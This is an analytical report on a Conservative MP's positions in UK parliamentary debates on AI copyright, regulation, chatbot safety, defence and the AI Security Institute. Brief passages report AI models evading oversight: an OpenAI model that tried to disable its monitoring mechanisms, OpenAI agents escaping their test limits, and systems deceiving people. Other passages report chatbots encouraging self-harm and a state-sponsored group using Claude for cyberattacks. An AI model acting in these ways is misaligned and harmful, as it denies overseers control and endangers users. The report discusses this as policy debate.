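The Lords insisted on the amendment on 4 June, although Kidron promised to accept whatever the Commons decided next. When it returned to the Commons on 10 June, Spencer recited a parody of Julia Donaldson's children's book *The Gruffalo*. In it, an AI meets a book in a wood and invites it home. The book replies that the AI must ask its author first, but the AI decides to scrape the text anyway. The AI then meets the author, and the poem ends by telling it to license or buy what it wants and be open about what it takes. The poem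 argues for permission and payment as well as disclosure, which went further than 49F.

Spencer said that the amendment did not restrict the government's choice of policy and only drew "a line in the sand". This slightly overstated the government's freedom, because 49F required the draft bill to cover enforcement. But ministers could still have decided what transparency should involve.

Labour's Emily Darlington then asked why the Conservatives had done nothing in office, when companies had been taking creative work for years. Spencer replied that the last government had neither published a consultation calling the law uncertain nor announced that it preferred an opt-out. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party said the Conservatives had not understood the threat from AI, had not cared about the part they did understand, and should apologise.

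Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, defended Spencer, pointing out that the last government had set up a working group of AI companies and creative industries. When Kyle called out that the Conservatives had cancelled it, Dinenage said the AI companies had walked away, and warned that Labour was about to repeat the experiment (Westminster Brief).

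Darlington's criticism was stronger than Spencer's reply. The consultation may have alarmed creators, but it could not have caused copying that took place before December 2024. Dinenage showed that the Conservatives had tried something, but it was voluntary and it failed. Its failure supports the case for a legal duty but weakens the party's claim to have handled the problem better.

### What the Act requires

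Bryant offered the Lords three concessions on 10 June. The copyright report would also cover models trained overseas and the enforcement of any new rules. The report and the economic assessment would be due within nine months of the bill becoming law instead of 12, and the technology secretary would have to make a progress statement within six. He warned that further delay could endanger the EU's decision to let personal data flow freely to Britain. He said he was "mystified" that the Conservatives were still resisting, because the government had added almost everything in their earlier amendments. His claim was broadly true of the plans in new clause 20, but not of the formal restatement or the watermark standard.

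Peers gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law that month without a transparency duty on AI companies. The Act leaves copyright law unchanged but requires the government to assess the economic effects of all four consultation options on copyright owners and on people who develop or use AI. The government must also make proposals on technical controls, access to data, disclosure by AI companies and licensing.

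The Lords minister, Maggie Jones, soon had to clarify what the government could do next. In her *Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Forsyth* (2025), she acknowledged that she might have suggested in the final debate that ministers already had a specific statutory power to legislate on transparency. Spencer and the Lords had been seeking a commitment of that kind.

The progress statement was due by December 2025, and the report and economic assessment by March 2026. Spencer returned to the subject on 10 December 2025, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). He asked Narayan how the government would support the growth of the British AI industry, including by "securing lawful access to reliable datasets for training". He kept his earlier condition that companies should respect copyright by specifying "lawful" access, but he did not repeat his call for them to disclose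 what they had used.

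## When AI should be regulated, and how Britain should meet its risks

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened the Westminster Hall debate of 10 December 2025 by asking for an AI bill, as Parallel Parliament (2025) records. Spencer, replying for the Opposition, called AI a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" that also carried risks. He criticised Labour for not saying what it would regulate, asked about harm to children, and said AI's role in defence was perhaps the most pressing issue.

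### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Such a law would apply to the developers, whatever their customers did with the models. In office, ministers have preferred to regulate AI "at the point of use", which means applying existing law in each field. Equality law, for example, covers an employer whose recruitment software discriminates against women.

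In July 2025 an MP asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and she announced no new powers. Early that December, Liz Kendall gave evidence to the Commons technology committee. In a later debate, Spencer said Kendall had suggested there would be no "generally applicable" AI law in this Parliament. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, said Kendall had promised to legislate where necessary but had not committed to an AI bill. Narayan then said he could not predict future sessions but would keep MPs informed about the timing of any consultation.

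Spencer called the government "completely inconsistent". Labour had delayed, giving no date for a bill after 17 months in power, but its statements conflicted less than he suggested. The manifesto had promised a law for a few companies, and by Spencer's own account Kendall had ruled out only a general law.

The narrower law has still not appeared. In September 2026 the government declined to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was still "exploring" measures aimed at national security risks. Andy Burnham's AI safety announcement of 30 November 2026 contained no bill to regulate the most powerful models.

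### Did Spencer propose a law of his own?

Spencer's main complaint was that uncertainty damages public confidence in AI and discourages businesses from investing. He gave no examples or figures. As with copyright, the argument supports any clear decision, even a firm promise never to pass an AI law.

Spencer came closest to choosing between them when he warned against "the route that the EU has taken". The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. Mohamed had praised it, and the Labour MP Sarah Russell wanted Britain to consider aligning with it. In this speech, Spencer asked for certainty but did not say which of the Act's rules he would avoid, and he did not propose a different law. He acknowledged that regulating AI was difficult, then called for a plan to teach children the skills they would need and to retrain workers whose jobs AI might change. Such a plan could help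 people adapt to AI, but it would not regulate it.

He made a more specific proposal two months later, on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill strengthens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. On 5 February 2026 Spencer moved an amendment to Clause 15, which deals with reporting incidents. It added as a consideration whether an incident involved "failure modes not previously observed in the relevant sector" and materially involved autonomous or adaptive machine-learning systems. The amendment's text, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), included cases where someone had limited or prevented the damage.

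Suppose software controlling a water company's pumps fails in a way nobody in the industry has seen before, and an engineer corrects it before customers notice. Under Spencer's amendment, the novelty of the failure would have counted even though the taps kept running. This was sensible because other companies may use the same software and could learn from the near miss. But the amendment covered services that use AI, and would not have required an AI developer to test a model before releasing it.

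According to Beyond the Vote, Spencer withdrew an amendment at the end of that sitting, probably this one. MPs often withdraw amendments in committee after using them to get an answer from the minister. Sobel later proposed a much stronger addition to the same bill. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* includes the text, which would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency.

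### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on search engines and on services where users can encounter each other's content. A private conversation between one person and a chatbot does not clearly fall into either category. Before the December debate, Spencer and other MPs had pressed the government to say whether the Act covered "one-to-one and personal agent AI chatbots", and Narayan had confirmed that the government had commissioned work to look for loopholes. At the debate, Spencer asked him for an update, citing reports of chatbots promoting suicide and self-harm.

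Other MPs gave examples. Emily Darlington said that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had told a ten-year-old to touch a live electrical wire. Danny Chambers, a Liberal Democrat, said chatbots sometimes told people with eating disorders how to lose even more weight. Mohamed calculated from OpenAI's figures that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of a mental health emergency, and described reports of "AI psychosis", in which delusions begin or get worse as someone uses a chatbot. Spencer, who had studied psychosis as a psychiatrist, did not take up this point and spoke only about the risk to children.

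Narayan replied that Kendall had urged Ofcom, the regulator, to use its existing powers to make the chatbots covered by the Act safe for children, and that the government would also consider what more it could do. He invited MPs to write to him if they knew of gaps. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, had already told him that Ofcom said the Act did not cover certain harms from chatbots.

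Spencer had a stronger case for demanding clarity here than on the promised AI bill, because companies needed to know whether a law already in force applied to them, and the minister could not fully tell them. Spencer had also asked what the government was doing about automated accounts that spread political deepfakes during elections, but Narayan did not answer.

By February 2026 Spencer was concentrating on social media. On 4 February he said Conservative MPs backed a ban for under-16s and asked Kendall whether she did too (Parallel Parliament). In her reply she accused an unnamed Conservative spokesperson of calling the government's dispute with X over its chatbot, Grok, a "legal grey area". Banning children from social media would not by itself settle which rules apply to a private chatbot.

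### Would hostile states keep an agreement?

Mohamed's argument for an AI bill went well beyond chatbots. He said companies were trying to build AI that could outperform people at every intellectual task, and were using AI to speed up the work. He quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who says that on the current approach "we will eventually lose control over the machines". Mohamed also said that existing systems had already deceived people and tried to get round restrictions. He concluded that Britain should legislate before AI systems became too capable to control.

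Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, wanted the law to require that the most powerful models be evaluated before release and that companies be open about safety. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru supported a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and under democratic control. He accepted that a ban would work only if it were global, and asked the government to bring the United States, China and the EU together to negotiate.

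Spencer answered that expecting hostile states to observe international protocols on AI was "naive at best and dangerous at worst". He said AI was already indispensable to defence, citing drones in Ukraine and the growing need to detect and stop cyber and biological threats. He argued that Britain and its allies therefore had to be able to counter AI systems that did not comply with their norms, and that Britain should develop its capabilities "at speed".

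This argument is a serious problem for Lake's ban, which depends on rivals obeying it. A state that secretly continued its research could gain a military advantage over those that stopped. But states sometimes make arms agreements with rivals they distrust, and use inspections to check compliance. Spencer did not consider whether inspectors could verify an agreement on AI, or whether a hostile government might comply because it also feared losing control of the technology.

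His objection is much weaker against Dodds's proposal, because Parliament could require companies to test models before releasing them in Britain whatever China did. Mohamed cited Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the American company's AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attack shows why Britain needs defences, but also that a hostile state can use a Western company's product, so better safeguards at that company would be part of those defences.

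Spencer also does not answer the fear that developers will lose control of their own systems. Stronger British AI might help to stop an enemy's attack, but building it faster would leave less time to find out whether it was safe. An MP planning a bill to ban superintelligence later argued in PoliticsHome that no country could wield a superintelligent system as a weapon, because it would threaten the country that built it too. That claim assumes nobody finds a way to control such a system. Spencer neither accepted nor disputed the MP's claim. He asked ministers to guard against "the most serious emerging risks" but did not say how.

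Narayan did not commit to a ban or to a date for legislation. He said the government was working with allies on security standards and on norms for the most advanced AI, and discussing AI at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations. In Britain, he defended regulating AI at the point of use. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, gave him some support, comparing the regulation of AI as a technology to regulating a wheel instead of a car. The analogy fits a recruitment tool better than it fits Mohamed's main worry, because a developer could lose control of a model before any customer had used it.

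### "Always the agent and never the principal"

Spencer also told MPs that "AI must always be the agent and never the principal". In law and economics, a principal decides what they want and an agent acts for them. For example, a house seller, as the principal, may leave an estate agent to arrange viewings, but the seller decides whether to accept an offer. The phrase suggests that people should set AI's aims and keep the final say.

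He did not develop the idea in the speech, and it does not settle the difficult cases. Software defending a power station may have to block an attack within seconds, before anyone can approve the decision. The software could still be an agent if people had chosen its task and limits in advance, but they would have left much of the judgement to it.

An AI agent may also disobey its principal. Lake told the debate that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had found an OpenAI model trying to disable the mechanisms monitoring it. The problem became more pressing in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then asked Narayan for an update in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Spencer's principle describes the right relationship between people and AI, but making it work requires testing and monitoring.

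### The AI Security Institute

Spencer credited the last Conservative government with holding the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and founding what is now the AI Security Institute. Labour does not dispute this. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026 that it was "credit to Rishi Sunak" that the Institute existed, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

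The government changed the Institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, complained in the December debate that this had narrowed its work to crime and national security, leaving out bias, discrimination and free expression. Collins also disliked the change. Spencer mentioned the new name without criticising it. However, the Institute continued to study dangerous AI behaviour. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about its work, Kyle said risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

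Mohamed was more concerned about the Institute's powers. He said it depended on the goodwill of AI companies, which had no legal duty to cooperate. Narayan replied that the Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and that companies had used its findings to improve their safeguards. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the Institute was one of a handful of organisations that had examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

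These are considerable achievements for a voluntary system, but a company could still refuse access to its next model. Sunak said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Legal powers would be one way to guarantee that they aren't. Spencer did not say in his December speech whether the Institute should have such powers, or how much money it should receive.

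### Computing power, energy and British suppliers

Spencer wanted the government to tackle high energy costs and the shortage of investment so that Britain could develop AI quickly. During the cyber bill's committee stage, he described a bottleneck in cloud computing, in which he included data centres, processing power and access to large language models, the technology behind chatbots (Beyond the Vote). He also returned to energy costs, saying that the cloud companies he had met complained of the "crippling cost of energy in the UK", before the chair cut him off (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

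He was also wary of what the bill would cost small businesses, and questioned how many could afford the security measures under discussion. This concern is in tension with his worry about hostile states, since attackers can use a poorly protected supplier to reach a larger target. At an earlier evidence session, he asked the security company Fortinet how the government could help smaller firms protect themselves while keeping regulation proportionate.

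Spencer had been asking about Britain's dependence on American technology since February 2025. The competition regulator was then considering action over Amazon's and Microsoft's positions in cloud computing, and he asked Kyle how the government would buy cloud services. Kyle said he could not comment on the regulator, but promised AI infrastructure that would store and process data in Britain. In November Spencer asked about the risk to government services from relying on "US big tech" instead of supporting smaller British companies. Ian Murray answered mainly about broadband and mobile coverage, but added that resilience was a key part of the government's plans (Parallel Parliament).

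Events in 2026 made Spencer's question more important. During the Lords exchange in June, a peer said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw Mythos and Fable from everyone who was not a US citizen. A country with no strong AI of its own has little protection against such an order, and buying from a smaller British cloud company would not replace those models. The minister said the government was spending £1.6 billion on British AI, with £500 million for investment in companies and £1.1 billion for its hardware plan.

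On 18 March 2026 Spencer told Kendall that "modern warfare is technological warfare". He asked whether she had given priority to drones, space, cyber security or chips when discussing defence investment with the defence secretary. Kendall named none of them as a priority. She said Labour had given UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, its biggest settlement ever, while the Conservatives wanted to cut its budget by £6 billion, which she claimed would wipe out all the agency's AI funding.

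That was an opponent's account of Conservative plans, and the size of the cut does not show which programmes would go. But if Spencer's party wants to develop AI faster while spending less on public research, it needs to explain where the money would come from. Private investment could pay for some of it, especially if energy became cheaper, but companies have less reason to fund early research that their competitors can also use.

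### Burnham and the Institute's warning

The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. In a passage Burnham read to MPs the next day, the Institute said it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. It also said current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

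Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four aims: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The first aim is close to Spencer's view that AI should only ever be an agent.

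Spencer's doubts about international protocols apply to this plan, because the G20 includes China and Russia. Independent checks could partly address his doubts, if those countries allowed them. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside AI companies. He did not explain to MPs how Britain would find out about a secret military project.

The Institute's warning weakens the case for simply going faster, because it concerns the same gap between AI's abilities and people's control over it that Mohamed described a year earlier. But Burnham's figures on cyberattacks support Spencer's emphasis on defence. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham said AI had probably also helped the attackers who had just struck the Department for Work and Pensions.

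The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still not law. In committee in February, Spencer had asked how it would treat a data centre that served both the Crown and commercial customers. After the attack on the department, the government promised an amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services.
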